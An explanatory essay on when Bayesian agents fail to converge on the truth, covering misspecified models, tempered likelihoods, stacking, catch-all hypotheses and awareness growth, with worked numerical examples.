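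The agent nevertheless gives all these sequences together a probability of zero. Belot objects that a Bayesian agent isn't allowed to think it might fail. He doesn't blame it for failing, since every other open-minded method of guessing also fails on typical sequences. Changing the prior doesn't solve the problem, because each prior fails on infinitely many sequences and gives them zero probability.

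### Replies to Belot

One reply is that topological typicality is a bad guide to what an agent should expect. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, mentions that a fair coin produces, with probability 1, a sequence in which the share of 1s approaches one half, yet such sequences are topologically atypical. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object that Belot's conditions require extreme prior credences about long-run frequencies. They propose judging modesty by whether new evidence can resolve disagreements between agents, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. This reply seriously weakens the claim that failure is to be expected, but the agent must still give failure probability zero.

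*Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) would allow an agent to doubt that its weights will converge on the true theory, provided the agent gives up countable additivity. This rule says that the probability that one of an endless list of incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Without it, an agent could give 50% to a machine printing 1s forever and 50% to it switching to 0s at some point, while giving zero to it switching on any particular trial. After a million 1s, the agent's credence that the machine will never switch would still be 50%. If the machine never switches, the agent will never become confident of this, and it can know that in advance.

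This freedom has a drawback. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong et al., 2021) shows that the modest credences proposed by Elga, and by Nielsen and Stewart in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), can lead an agent to become certain of something false. Suppose one of two lotteries draws a positive whole number. The first lottery draws each number n with probability 1/2ⁿ, while the second gives each particular number a probability of zero. Whatever number comes up, an agent that doesn't know which lottery took place will become certain that it was the first. The agent could have foreseen before the draw that it would be wrong if the second lottery took place.

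Simon Huttegger keeps the standard rules. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, he argues that Belot's worries largely disappear if convergence is about an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. His later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), uses mathematics with infinitely large numbers. If a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times and there is a last toss, an agent's credence that the last toss lands heads stays at 50% after any finite number of tosses. The agent can therefore admit that finite evidence won't bring it close to the truth about the last toss, while still expecting such evidence to show whether about half of the tosses land heads. Lévy's result remains true, but the agent no longer has to treat these two questions alike.

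Zaffora Blando finds that success is typical, even in the topological sense, for several classes of questions, roughly those that a finite stretch of data can answer approximately. More complex classes always include questions for which failure is typical in that sense.

Belot's argument is also consistent with the theorem about independent observations. If the machine in the example tosses a fair coin, it has zero probability of producing a sequence that keeps the agent changing its mind forever. If it prints a periodic sequence, the agent will eventually become confident of that. The agent risks changing its mind forever only if the machine works in a way that none of the agent's theories describes.

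## When no theory on the list is true

The convergence theorems assume the true theory is in the agent's set. If it isn't, statisticians call the set misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that real analyses almost never meet this assumption and that collecting more data generally doesn't help. More data gradually correct a bad prior, but they can't add a theory the agent left out.

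### Why the list is usually wrong

Most scientific theories are approximations. Newton's theory of gravity gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and general relativity, which gets it right, conflicts with quantum mechanics. An agent that asked only whether each theory is exactly true would have to give both a credence close to zero, although engineers rely on both. Statistical models include further simplifications, such as the assumption that every measurement contains the same amount of random error.

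An agent also can't expect to hold a complete model of a world that includes the agent. Its memory is part of that world, so a complete model would have to describe the memory, including the model stored there, along with everything else. In *Against strong bayesianism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that an ideal reasoner's hypotheses would have to include every way the universe could be, and that nobody has a high-level language for describing them all. He warns that this ideal may be a different type of thing from the reasoning it is supposed to idealize.

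### Agents that model each other

The problem gets worse when the world contains other agents who reason in the same way. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A Bayesian player spreads probability over the strategies the opponent might be using. If the opponent's actual strategy gets some of that probability, the player's prior contains a "grain of truth". Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players with such priors learn to predict each other.

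But the opponent is also a Bayesian player, so the set of strategies must include the best response of a player whose beliefs cover that same set. Some small sets meet this condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round (or forever) and then defects, but once either player defects, it defects in every later round. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, the best response is also in the set.

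Large sets of strategies usually don't contain the best response to a mixture of their own members. For example, the best response to a mixture of all computable strategies is not computable, so the set of computable strategies contains neither that response nor any opponent who plays it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, describes a large set that does work. Its strategies are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what such programs will do. A program could ask which of two symbols it is more likely to print and then print the other, making any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so the program prints each symbol half the time and neither is more likely. The resulting set can contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as the one doing the reasoning.

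In the 2025 paper, Cole Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a repeated game with known rules, their Bayesian players reach a point close to equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a trivial amount by changing strategy. If the players don't know the rules, the result holds for those who use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one theory at random from the posterior and acting for a time as if it were true.

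These players all have to consult the same oracle, which no ordinary program can fully replace. A program can get closer to the oracle's answers by calculating for longer, but it can't determine how close it is. The proofs therefore show that powerful agents could in principle have accurate theories of each other, but they give little reason to expect this of a real system with limited computing power.

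### The least wrong theory takes over

Suppose the laboratory's true success rate is 60%, and the agent still considers only theory A (50%) and theory B (80%). Each success still adds 0.47 nats to the log-odds on B, and each failure subtracts 0.92, so the average change per trial is 0.6 × 0.47 − 0.4 × 0.92, or about −0.085 nats. After a thousand trials, the odds on A are typically around 10³⁷ to 1.

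The evidence has made this agent's forecasts worse. With its original credences of 2/3 and 1/3, it gave the first trial a 60% chance of success, which happened to be right. After a thousand trials, it gives the next one a 50% chance.

A wins because its KL divergence from the truth is 0.020 nats, compared with 0.105 for B. Robert Berk published the general result in 1966. As Jewson restates it, when no theory on the list is true, a Bayesian agent learns which one has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, provided certain technical conditions hold. A posterior near 100% then means only that the other theories on the list are worse.

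A theory can also be roughly right and still have a large KL divergence from the truth, because the measure penalizes a theory without limit for giving a very low probability to something that happens. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 uses. Under one theory it never fails, and under another it fails one time in ten. At the first failure, the first theory's posterior probability drops to zero and the second theory gets all the weight. Yet the first theory's forecasts were off by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the second's by almost ten points. The severe penalty makes sense if a single failure would be a disaster, but it misleads an agent that only needs to know roughly how often the machine works.

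The agent doesn't settle on any theory if two of them are equally wrong. For A and B this happens at a true success rate of about 66.1%, where the average change in the log-odds is zero. The log-odds then wander at random, with a standard deviation of about 21 nats after a thousand trials. A change of 4.6 nats is enough to take a theory from 50% to 99%, so by then one of the two has a posterior above 99% in roughly four runs out of five, and which one is random. If the trials continue indefinitely, the agent keeps switching between near-certainty of A and near-certainty of B.

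### Overconfidence in evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use this effect to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Biologists compare possible family trees of species by calculating a posterior for each tree from DNA. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a posterior of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Posteriors of 100% have since become routine, and different analyses sometimes give near-certainty to trees that contradict each other.

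The simplest example is a fair coin and two equally wrong models, one giving heads a probability of 40% and the other 60%. Each model starts with a prior probability of 50%. After 1,000 tosses, both models keep a posterior probability above 1% only if the number of heads is between 495 and 505. This happens in about 27% of datasets. In the other 73%, one model's posterior has passed 99%. That share rises to 91% with 10,000 tosses and 99% with a million, even though the data favour neither model in the long run.

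In practice, one theory will usually be slightly less wrong than the other. Yang and Zhu replace the 40% model with one that gives heads 42%, which is closer to the truth and eventually wins. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. Such errors occur in more than 1% of datasets at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses, so the agent becomes confident long before its choice is reliable. The problem arises because the two models err in opposite directions, and the better model dominates if the choice is between 40% and 42%.

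Yang and Zhu found the same pattern in simulated DNA from four species. They let mutation rates vary along the DNA but analysed the results with a model that assumed a constant rate, so every tree was tested under a false assumption. The true tree was the least wrong, and its posterior probability would have approached 100% with unlimited data. With 10,000 positions, however, its posterior was below 1% in 25% of datasets, and the wrong trees had a posterior above 99% in 16.6%.

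A defender of Bayes' rule can call this user error, since adding a model that gives heads a 50% probability solves the coin problem. Yang and Zhu take this reply seriously but object that a method of inference shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model. The reply also does little to help an agent that doesn't know what is missing from its list.

### When the best theory on the list loses

With a short list of theories about independent trials, the agent will end up with the best theory on the list, unless there is a tie. But the conditions for Berk's result can fail in richer sets of theories. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives a fairly ordinary example where they seem to fail.

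Each model predicted a number y as a weighted sum of the first k of 50 input variables plus random noise, with k ranging from 0 to 50. In the simulated data, y was a weighted sum of the first four inputs plus noise. The models were wrong only in assuming that the noise was equally large everywhere. About half the data points had no noise, and their inputs and y were all exactly zero. The four-input model still contained the best available theory, with the smallest KL divergence, the correct weights and the correct average error.

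Standard Bayesian averaging did very badly. As data accumulated, the posterior moved towards models with far more than four inputs, predictions of y got worse, and the agent expected its errors to be smaller than they were. It recovered only with much more data, and recovery took longer with 100 available inputs than with 50. When the noise was constant, standard Bayes worked very well with either 50 or 100 inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that an agent with unlimited inputs would probably never recover, but say their simulations can't prove this.

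This happens because an average of wrong theories can predict better than any one of them. In the example with A and B, the average forecast 60% when neither theory did. In the experiment, the many-input models made nearly the same prediction when the inputs were zero and different predictions elsewhere. Their average therefore gave a narrow forecast at the noiseless points and a wide one at the rest, which no single model could do. As a result, the average had an excellent log-loss, even though each many-input model was poor on its own and their averaged prediction of y was inaccurate.

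After about 90 observations, the average was ahead of the best single theory by more than 30 nats. A lead that large was a warning that the models or priors were wrong, because its probability would have been below one in ten trillion if they had been right.

### Tempering the likelihood

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the agent learn more slowly. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

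posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. With η = 0.1, ten observations count as much as one would under Bayes' rule.

There is a justification for such changes that doesn't require a true theory. Jewson describes a result by which the ordinary posterior is the set of weights q that minimizes

(average log-loss of the theories under q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

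The first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. Someone who accepts this trade-off can use the posterior without believing any of the theories is true. Tempering multiplies the first term by η.

Choosing η is difficult. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tests a range of values by going through the data in order. Before each observation, it calculates the expected log-loss of predicting with a single theory drawn at random from the tempered posterior. It then selects the η with the lowest total. It doesn't score the averaged forecast, because the average can score well even when the individual theories are bad. In one version of the experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. It did far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong, and slightly worse when one was right.

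Tempering slows learning. If theory B is true, an agent that starts with a credence of one third in it needs about 27 trials on average to reach 99% without tempering, and about 270 with η = 0.1. If the true rate is 66.1%, a fixed η only postpones the overconfidence. An agent that starts from even odds and uses η = 0.1 is more than 99% sure of one theory in about 3% of runs after 1,000 trials. After 100,000 trials, that share is back above 80%.

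Some further evidence favours tempering. For a widely used family of regression models, *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) proves that a suitable η leads to the best available approximation even if the assumed noise is badly wrong, as long as extreme values are rare enough. It also gives examples with real data where tempering substantially outperforms standard Bayes. But the supplementary material to Grünwald and van Ommen's paper confirms that tempering can't solve some problems with wrong models. Jewson adds that a single η can't, in general, correct the stated uncertainty about every parameter at once.

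A more drastic change is to replace log-loss with a score that penalizes surprises less severely. This protects the agent against outliers, but the new score has no natural scale. Doubling every score doesn't change which theory ranks first, but it makes the agent more confident in that theory, so someone has to decide how much confidence a given score should produce.

### Stacking the forecasts

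An agent that mainly wants good predictions can use stacking, which picks the weights whose combined forecast would have scored best on observations left out when fitting the theories. If the true success rate is 60%, stacking gives about two thirds of the weight to A and one third to B. Its forecast stays close to 60% however many trials there are, while the Bayesian average moves to 50%. Yuling Yao and colleagues, who proposed a Bayesian version of stacking in 2018, recommend it for cases where none of the models is true.

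A stacking weight of one third on B doesn't mean that B has a one in three chance of being true, so the agent can't use it to decide which explanation to believe. The weights suit only the kind of forecast that the agent tuned them for. If the agent uses the same weights to average the theories' forecasts for three successes in a row, it gets 25%, when the true chance is about 22%. Stacking also can't combine forecasts of 50% and 80% into a forecast of 40%.

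Stacking is also weak because it treats past data as a fair sample of what will happen. Suppose 300 people have been tested for a disease and all are healthy. Under one theory nobody has the disease, and under another 1% of people do. Stacking gives all the weight to the first theory, so the agent considers a case impossible. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule leaves the second theory with a probability of about 5%.

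### Checking theories against the data

None of these methods lets the agent detect that its whole list is bad. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that Bayesian analysis should therefore include tests that a model can fail outright. In one such test, the posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and looks for ways the real data differ from them.

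Suppose theory A predicts about 500 successes in 1,000 trials, give or take 16, and theory B predicts about 800. If 600 trials succeed, A's posterior is almost 100% because B fits even worse, and the posterior doesn't show how badly A itself fits. The result is more than six standard deviations from A's prediction, and if A were true, a result that far off would have a probability of less than one in a billion.

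A check doesn't supply a better theory, and it finds only the kinds of failure that the analyst looks for. For example, a check on the total number of successes can miss that they come in long streaks. With enough data, every approximation fails some check, so the analyst has to judge which failures matter.

Gelman also avoids assigning probabilities to whole theories. He sees no point in claiming that Newton's laws had a posterior probability of 99% in 1850 and 0.01% by 1920. He would rather say that they fitted the evidence available in 1850, and that physicists later improved on them by studying where they failed. He still calculates probabilities within a model, but has admitted that he has no great answer to why anyone should trust them if the model is false.

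### Sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a theory to be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. A theory can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. An example is "The chance of success is always between 55% and 65%, and may vary in any way within that range." This can be true even if the agent has no idea what makes the chance vary, so the agent can include a true theory on its list without having a complete model of its world.

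The agent chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case that the theory allows. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next trial succeeds. At a price of 0.50, the agent buys it, because even in the worst case it expects to gain 0.05. At 0.60, it neither buys nor sells, because in the worst case either trade would lose 0.05 on average.

This agent no longer has a single probability for each outcome, so it can't always give a definite forecast. If its sets are wide, it turns down many bets it would probably have won, and if they are too narrow, they may still exclude the truth. Updating is also harder, because to stay consistent with its earlier plans, the agent has to keep track of what it stood to gain or lose in situations that didn't occur.

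### Should theories have degrees of truth?

Ngo has since argued for a deeper change, in which agents would judge theories by how close they are to the truth. The claims that the Earth is flat and that it is a sphere are both false, but the second is much closer to the truth. Their probabilities of being exactly true don't reflect this difference, since both are practically zero. In Ngo's view, Bayesian reasoning covers the special case where people have already formulated all the relevant hypotheses and only one of them is exactly true.

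Ngo also argues that degrees of truth should apply to whole models, not separate statements. For example, it is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. But together these statements imply that the Earth has no mountains. It is safer to treat the sphere as a model that works well for astronomy and badly for deciding where to ski. Ngo concedes that he can't define degrees of truth, and that Karl Popper's attempt failed for technical reasons.

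John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the discussion of Ngo's argument that people reason with large models, but he saw no need to leave the Bayesian framework. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off that figure might be. If the wording itself is vague, an agent can treat the intended meaning as one more unknown in its model. Wentworth allowed that even complete knowledge of the physical world might not settle what that meaning is.

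Mark Xu suggested measuring how true a model is by how much noise must be added to its predictions to get the best expected score. Newton's mechanics would need very little noise for planets and a lot for particles moving close to the speed of light. Adding noise is a practical way to make a rough theory assign sensible probabilities, but someone has to choose the right noise. The models in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment were wrong only in their assumption about noise.

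Another commenter mentioned reading a posterior as the probability that a theory is closer to the truth than the others on the list. Berk's result fits this reading if the agent has enough data and measures closeness by KL divergence. Ngo objected that the second-best theory could then score arbitrarily badly, even if it is almost as good as the best. The reading is also unreliable when data is limited. In Yang and Zhu's coin example, the model further from the truth had a posterior above 99% in about one dataset in seven.

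About a year later, Ngo wrote that he still stood by the argument but regretted beginning it with degrees of truth for single statements, because most formal versions of that idea seem useless to him. His main point had been that agents should reason with models. Wentworth's reply had not changed his mind much, because Ngo thinks vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability. He argues that an agent that gave 80% to "the Earth is a sphere" because "sphere" is vague would have to give at least 80% to the claim that all points on the surface are equally far from the centre, which is plainly false. But that conclusion doesn't follow if "sphere" is loose enough to include the Earth, because the points on such a sphere's surface need not all be equally far from its centre.

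## Theories that nobody has thought of yet

In the examples so far, someone had already written down the theories, even if all of them were wrong. In practice, the best theory may be one that nobody has thought of. Bayes' rule only moves probability between theories already on the list, so nineteenth-century astronomers could not have arrived at general relativity just by applying it to observations of Mercury's orbit.

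### Small worlds and large ones

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, discussed this limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by comparing two proverbs. Under "Look before you leap", an agent lists every state the world might be in and every plan it might follow, then chooses one plan for good. Under "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", the agent can leave some possibilities for later. Savage thought nobody could fully follow the first proverb, even when planning a picnic or playing chess. He therefore applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that leave out most distinctions. Economists now speak of a "large world" when an agent can't list all the relevant possibilities.

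The possible results of ten trials that each succeed or fail form a small world, but the possible explanations of why an experiment succeeds form a large one. Scientists usually treat part of a large world as if it were small. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, quotes the philosopher Abner Shimony, who wrote in 1970 that each investigation sets up a "local" universe of discourse in which the axioms of probability hold. Calculations within that universe can be correct even if it leaves out relevant possibilities.

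An AI system that makes long-term decisions could do lasting damage by failing to think of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers systems that commit themselves to a strategy in advance. If a system commits before such a possibility has occurred to it, such as a view of fairness that the other side in a negotiation might hold, it may be stuck with a strategy it would never have chosen had it thought of that possibility. The earlier it commits, the less time it has had to think of such possibilities.

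### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The worry is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill wrote that a hypothesis can't count as probably true just because it fits the known facts, since a thousand others that our minds can't conceive may fit them equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes this passage and a later one by the physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem argued that even if an experiment refuted the theory that light is a stream of particles, it wouldn't prove the rival theory that light is a wave, because light might be something else altogether.

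The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into a historical argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible ones. Stanford argues that they usually haven't. According to Votsis's summary of the book, scientists have failed throughout history to conceive of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

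*Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* points out that Stanford takes his cases from biology, whereas philosophers had mostly debated such questions using examples from physics. In one case, from 1868, Charles Darwin proposed that cells all over the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's features to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material. August Weismann later built his theory on that idea. But Weismann assumed that each type of cell in a growing embryo receives only the hereditary material it needs. He overlooked the possibility, which biologists now accept, that nearly every cell keeps the full set and uses different parts of it. A posterior of 99% for Darwin's theory in 1868 would have meant only that it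 was far more probable than the rivals people had thought of.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, sees two familiar arguments at work here: that evidence can fit several theories, and that scientists have had to abandon many successful ones. Chakravartty calls the new argument a "red herring". Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, replies that, unlike the older arguments, it explains why science goes wrong when it does.

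In 2008, Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the more damaging objection that one scientist's failure to think of an alternative doesn't show that the whole scientific community would fail. The heredity case partly supports them. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton was working on the idea of shared inherited material within a few years of Darwin's proposal. But the community still missed the modern theory for decades. It is harder to say how far this lesson applies today, when many more scientists are looking for alternatives with much better instruments.

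Even if Stanford is right, his argument doesn't establish how likely it is that a particular theory has an unconceived rival, or whether that rival would make different predictions about anything that matters to the agent. It shows only that the agent should reserve some probability for theories nobody has thought of.

### A reserve for "none of these"

Shimony proposed that the agent add a catch-all to its list, the hypothesis that the true theory is one that nobody has formulated yet. The credences then add up to 1 without the agent assuming that its list of known theories is complete.

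An example in *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) shows both the appeal of the catch-all and its main weakness. A food inspector uses paper strips to test a restaurant's dishes for *Salmonella*. She considers two theories. If the kitchen follows the safety rules, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes, and all of them test positive.

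The likelihood of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for the safe kitchen, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for the unsafe one. If she started with even odds and no catch-all, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is unsafe. Suppose she had instead reserved a probability τ for the catch-all and divided the rest equally. The posterior of the unsafe kitchen is then

½(1 − τ) × 0.00032 / [½(1 − τ) × (0.00032 + 10⁻¹⁰) + τx]

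where x is the catch-all's likelihood, the probability of five positive tests if the truth is something she hasn't thought of. The posterior depends enormously on x:

| Likelihood of the catch-all (x) | Posterior of "unsafe" if τ = 1% | Posterior of "unsafe" if τ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.00032 | 98% | 82% |
| 1/32 | 34% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The inspector has no way to choose a row. For a theory with adjustable parameters, she could average the likelihood over a prior on the parameters. But the catch-all contains every probability distribution that no known theory produces, and she has no prior over those. They range from distributions that make five positive tests certain to ones that make them impossible. Her forecast for the sixth dish also depends on the unknown x, so she can't make a definite prediction either.

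In every cell of the table, "unsafe" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "safe", because τ and x cancel when one posterior is divided by the other. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that the agent should leave the catch-all's prior and likelihood unspecified and make only comparisons or conditional claims, such as "If one of these two theories is true, the kitchen is almost certainly unsafe." They accept that this is a real loss. An inspector deciding whether to close the restaurant needs to know how probable it is that the kitchen is unsafe, and she can't get that from a ratio to one other theory.

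The philosopher John Earman also objected that later theories get smaller and smaller priors, because the agent has to take each new theory's prior out of the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth gets about 0.01%. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a definite size, but an agent that needs definite probabilities can't do the same.

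De Canson defends the catch-all against the charge that it is too obscure to have a probability. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, without being able to say what else it might be. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many theories have failed can be confident that the current ones will fail. De Canson adds that it is just as hard to assign probabilities to many ordinary hypotheses. This is a good argument against banning the catch-all, and experience could sometimes supply rough values. If the inspector knew that one in fifty of her past investigations had ended with an explanation she hadn't considered at the start, she could begin with a τ of 2%. A likelihood is harder to estimate from such a record, since few agents have seen enough similar surprises to know how often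 such surprises produce a particular result.

### Keeping the old ratios

Whether or not the agent holds a reserve, it has to revise its credences when a new possibility occurs to it. Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013, which they named reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent had already considered, then

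P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P is the agent's credence before the new possibility occurred to it and P⁺ its credence afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, an agent that rules out some possibilities keeps the ratios among the rest. Reverse Bayesianism applies the same principle to adding possibilities.

Suppose an agent gives 40% to rain tomorrow, 10% to snow and the rest to other kinds of weather. It then realizes that there might be mist and gives that 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other credences shrink by a fifth, to 32% for rain and 8% for snow, so rain is still four times as probable as snow. In *Probabilistic sophistication and reverse Bayesianism* (2015), Karni and Vierø show that this rule doesn't depend on the standard assumption that people maximize expected utility. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) extends the rule to discoveries that also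 rule out some of the old possibilities.

The rule doesn't determine how much credence mist should get. Giving it 2% would have preserved the ratios equally well. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, narrow the choice, but only by adding a further assumption.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You should now be less confident of an affair relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, because the party would explain the secrecy without an affair.

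A defender could say that you first become aware of the party with the ratios unchanged, and then revise them in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because you learn nothing in the second step that could justify the change. They allow that the rule may hold for scientific theories that exclude each other, which is the case that matters most for an agent with a list of rival theories. The party is different because it is a further fact that bears on which of the old possibilities is true, not a rival to friendship.

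### Two cases with the same form

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) gives two examples that cause trouble even for restricted versions of the rule. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give 50% each to the landlord and Bob. It then occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 50% each to heads and the lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

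Reasonable credences might change as follows:

| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 1/2, Bob 1/2 | Landlord 1/3, Bob 1/3, other tenant 1/3 |
| Coin | Heads 1/2, lion 1/2 | Heads 1/2, lion 1/4, Stonehenge 1/4 |

In the shower example, the new possibility takes probability from both old ones, and the ratio of landlord to Bob stays the same. In the coin example, it takes probability only from the lion, because a second possible design for the tails side can't make tails more likely. Yet the two examples have the same logical form. Each starts with two exclusive possibilities, one of which turns out to be only one way for something broader to happen (a tenant singing, or the coin landing tails).

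Reverse Bayesianism gives an absurd result if it is applied to every pair of propositions. Before you thought of the second tenant, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both had a probability of 50%. If their ratio has to stay at 1, the possibility that the singer is the second tenant must get a probability of zero. The same argument rules out Stonehenge. Any restriction based only on the logical form of the possibilities and their old credences will treat the two examples alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

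Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you were visiting Bob for the first time, in what looked like shared accommodation, a second tenant would hardly surprise you. But if you had often stayed there and nobody had ever mentioned one, you would be astonished. Your list of credences was the same in both cases, so the difference in surprise must come from something that wasn't on the list.

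Suppose an agent is weighing two theories, that dark energy is constant and that it changes over time, and a cosmologist invents a new way for it to change. The agent could treat this as a third theory and reduce the probabilities of the other two equally. It could also treat it as a new version of "dark energy changes" and leave the probability of constant dark energy as it was. The agent needs background knowledge to choose between these options. Pettigrew writes that epistemologists still don't have a satisfactory account of how credences should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities.

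### When a theory arrives after the data

Five positive tests out of five are surprising even for an unsafe kitchen, so Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector starts to doubt her equipment. If the strips were contaminated, every test would come out positive whatever was in the food. Under their proposal, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, she takes the new theory into account as follows:

1. She takes the theory out of the catch-all and gives it the prior she thinks it should have had before the tests.
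2. She scales down the priors of the two old theories, keeping their ratio.
3. She calculates the new theory's likelihood for the five tests, which is 1.
4. She applies Bayes' rule to all three theories, still on the assumption that one of them is true.

If the three priors are equal, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as an unsafe kitchen, and its posterior is 99.97%. An unsafe kitchen, which had seemed almost certain, now has a probability of 0.03%.

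Equal priors give a theory of faulty equipment too much weight. If the inspector thinks that only one batch of strips in 1,000 is contaminated, the posterior probability of contamination is 86%. If she thinks it is one in 10,000, the posterior is 38%. She has to choose this prior after seeing the results, when she already knows which values would let her dismiss them. Records of how often strips are faulty would help, but most new scientific theories have no such records.

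Standard Bayesian agents are guaranteed to learn to predict as well as the true theory if it has a positive prior. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* finds that open-minded agents can lose this guarantee, even after someone proposes the true theory, if people keep proposing false theories tailored to past data. Suppose a coin is fair, and after 20 tosses someone proposes that those exact results were bound to happen and that the next toss will be heads. This theory gives the data a probability of 1, about a million times as much as the fair-coin theory does. Even with a prior of only one in 1,000, it becomes about 1,000 times as probable as the fair-coin theory. When a toss refutes it, someone can propose another theory that fits all the results so far.

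A prior based on description length would protect the agent in this example, because writing 20 random results into a theory adds about 20 bits to its description and cuts its weight by a factor of about a million. The paper's own fix also works with other priors. It gives each new theory the same likelihood on past data as the agent's forecasts had, so the theory can gain weight only through its later predictions.

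The repair wastes evidence when the new theory is right. If the inspector gave contamination a prior of one in 1,000, the five positive tests she already had would not raise that probability. Each further positive test would multiply its odds by about five, so she would have to repeat the whole experiment and get five more positives to bring it to 76%.

### Is weighing theories the easy part?

All these rules apply only after someone has come up with the new theory. Ngo argues that most of the work of science happens before that point. His example is quantum gravity, the attempt to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity. One bit of evidence doubles a theory's odds, so 20 bits raise a theory from one in a million to about even odds. If every doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed a single usable bit, Ngo writes, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. He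 thinks they haven't because almost all the work lies in building sophisticated models, and Bayesian reasoning helps very little with that.

The quantum gravity example is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of evidence would hold physicists back even if the right theory were already on their list. Most of the proposed theories differ only under conditions that no experiment can reach, so doctoral research on them may have produced hardly any evidence favoring one over another. But the example does show that years of expert work can be valuable without changing the weight given to any finished theory.

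The discovery of Neptune shows the difference between evaluating theories and creating them. By the 1820s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Eschker and Liu (2024), in *Towards Strong AI*, list three available explanations: Newton's law might fail at great distances, the observations might be wrong, or an unknown planet might be pulling on Uranus. An agent could easily have spread its credence over these. It was harder to turn "an unknown planet" into a theory that predicted the planet's position. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams did this independently with long calculations, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found the planet very close to Le Verrier's position. Eschker and Liu therefore treat creating a new model as a separate step from evaluating it.

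Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury and predicted another unknown planet, which turned out not to exist. This time the list of explanations did not include the right one.

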